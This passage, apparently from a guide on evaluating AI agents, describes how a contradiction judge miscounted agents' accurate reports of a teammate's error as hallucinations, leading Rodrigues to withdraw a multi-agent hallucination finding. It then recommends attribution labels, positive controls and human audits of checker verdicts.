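- Name the versions of the game and the checker behind each result.
- After regrading old runs, list every verdict that changed, and stop if too many replayed steps no longer match the record.
- Attach known errors to the data file itself, since people who download it may never see a notice on a web page.

A judge can also count an agent's accurate report of a teammate's error as a hallucination. In June 2026, a preprint by Rodrigues reported that AI agents planning a trip together hallucinated more when they could read each other's messages. One agent had been given the wrong destination, and the error seemed to spread to its teammates. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws that claim. In a later version of the experiment, the judge had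 flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including sentences such as "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

The outputs from the original preprint no longer exist, so Rodrigues re-scored those from the later version. In that version, sharing messages had raised the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554, an increase of 0.265. Three new judges labelled each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. When only wrong assertions counted as hallucinations, sharing messages changed the rate by −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs by teammates that had seen the wrong destination, 49 only attributed it to someone else and one gave the right destination.

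In 40 new trials per condition, the change was −0.051 when two judges had to agree that an assertion was wrong and +0.016 when one judge was enough. Neither figure is close to the original increase, but a small effect remains possible. No person has labelled the outputs yet.

A judge could make the same mistake with a single agent's notes. An agent that writes "my notes say I have the key, but the inventory lists only the lamp" is correcting an error, but a judge that looks for the false claim would count the correction as an error. Fixed questions with fixed answers mostly avoid this problem, while free-form notes need Rodrigues's four labels.

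Rodrigues also recommends a positive control, a set of cases with known false assertions, to show that the score can detect them. In the trip experiment, planting errors raised the rate of wrong assertions by 0.12. Nearly all of that increase came from the agent that was instructed to state the wrong details, so the control doesn't show that the judges would notice a teammate adopting them. For a game log, the planted errors should resemble the ones that matter, such as reporting that the player still has a key it dropped ten steps earlier.

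Finally, people should review a random sample of the checker's verdicts, writing down their own before seeing the checker's. If they find no mistakes in 100 verdicts, the checker's error rate is probably below 3%.
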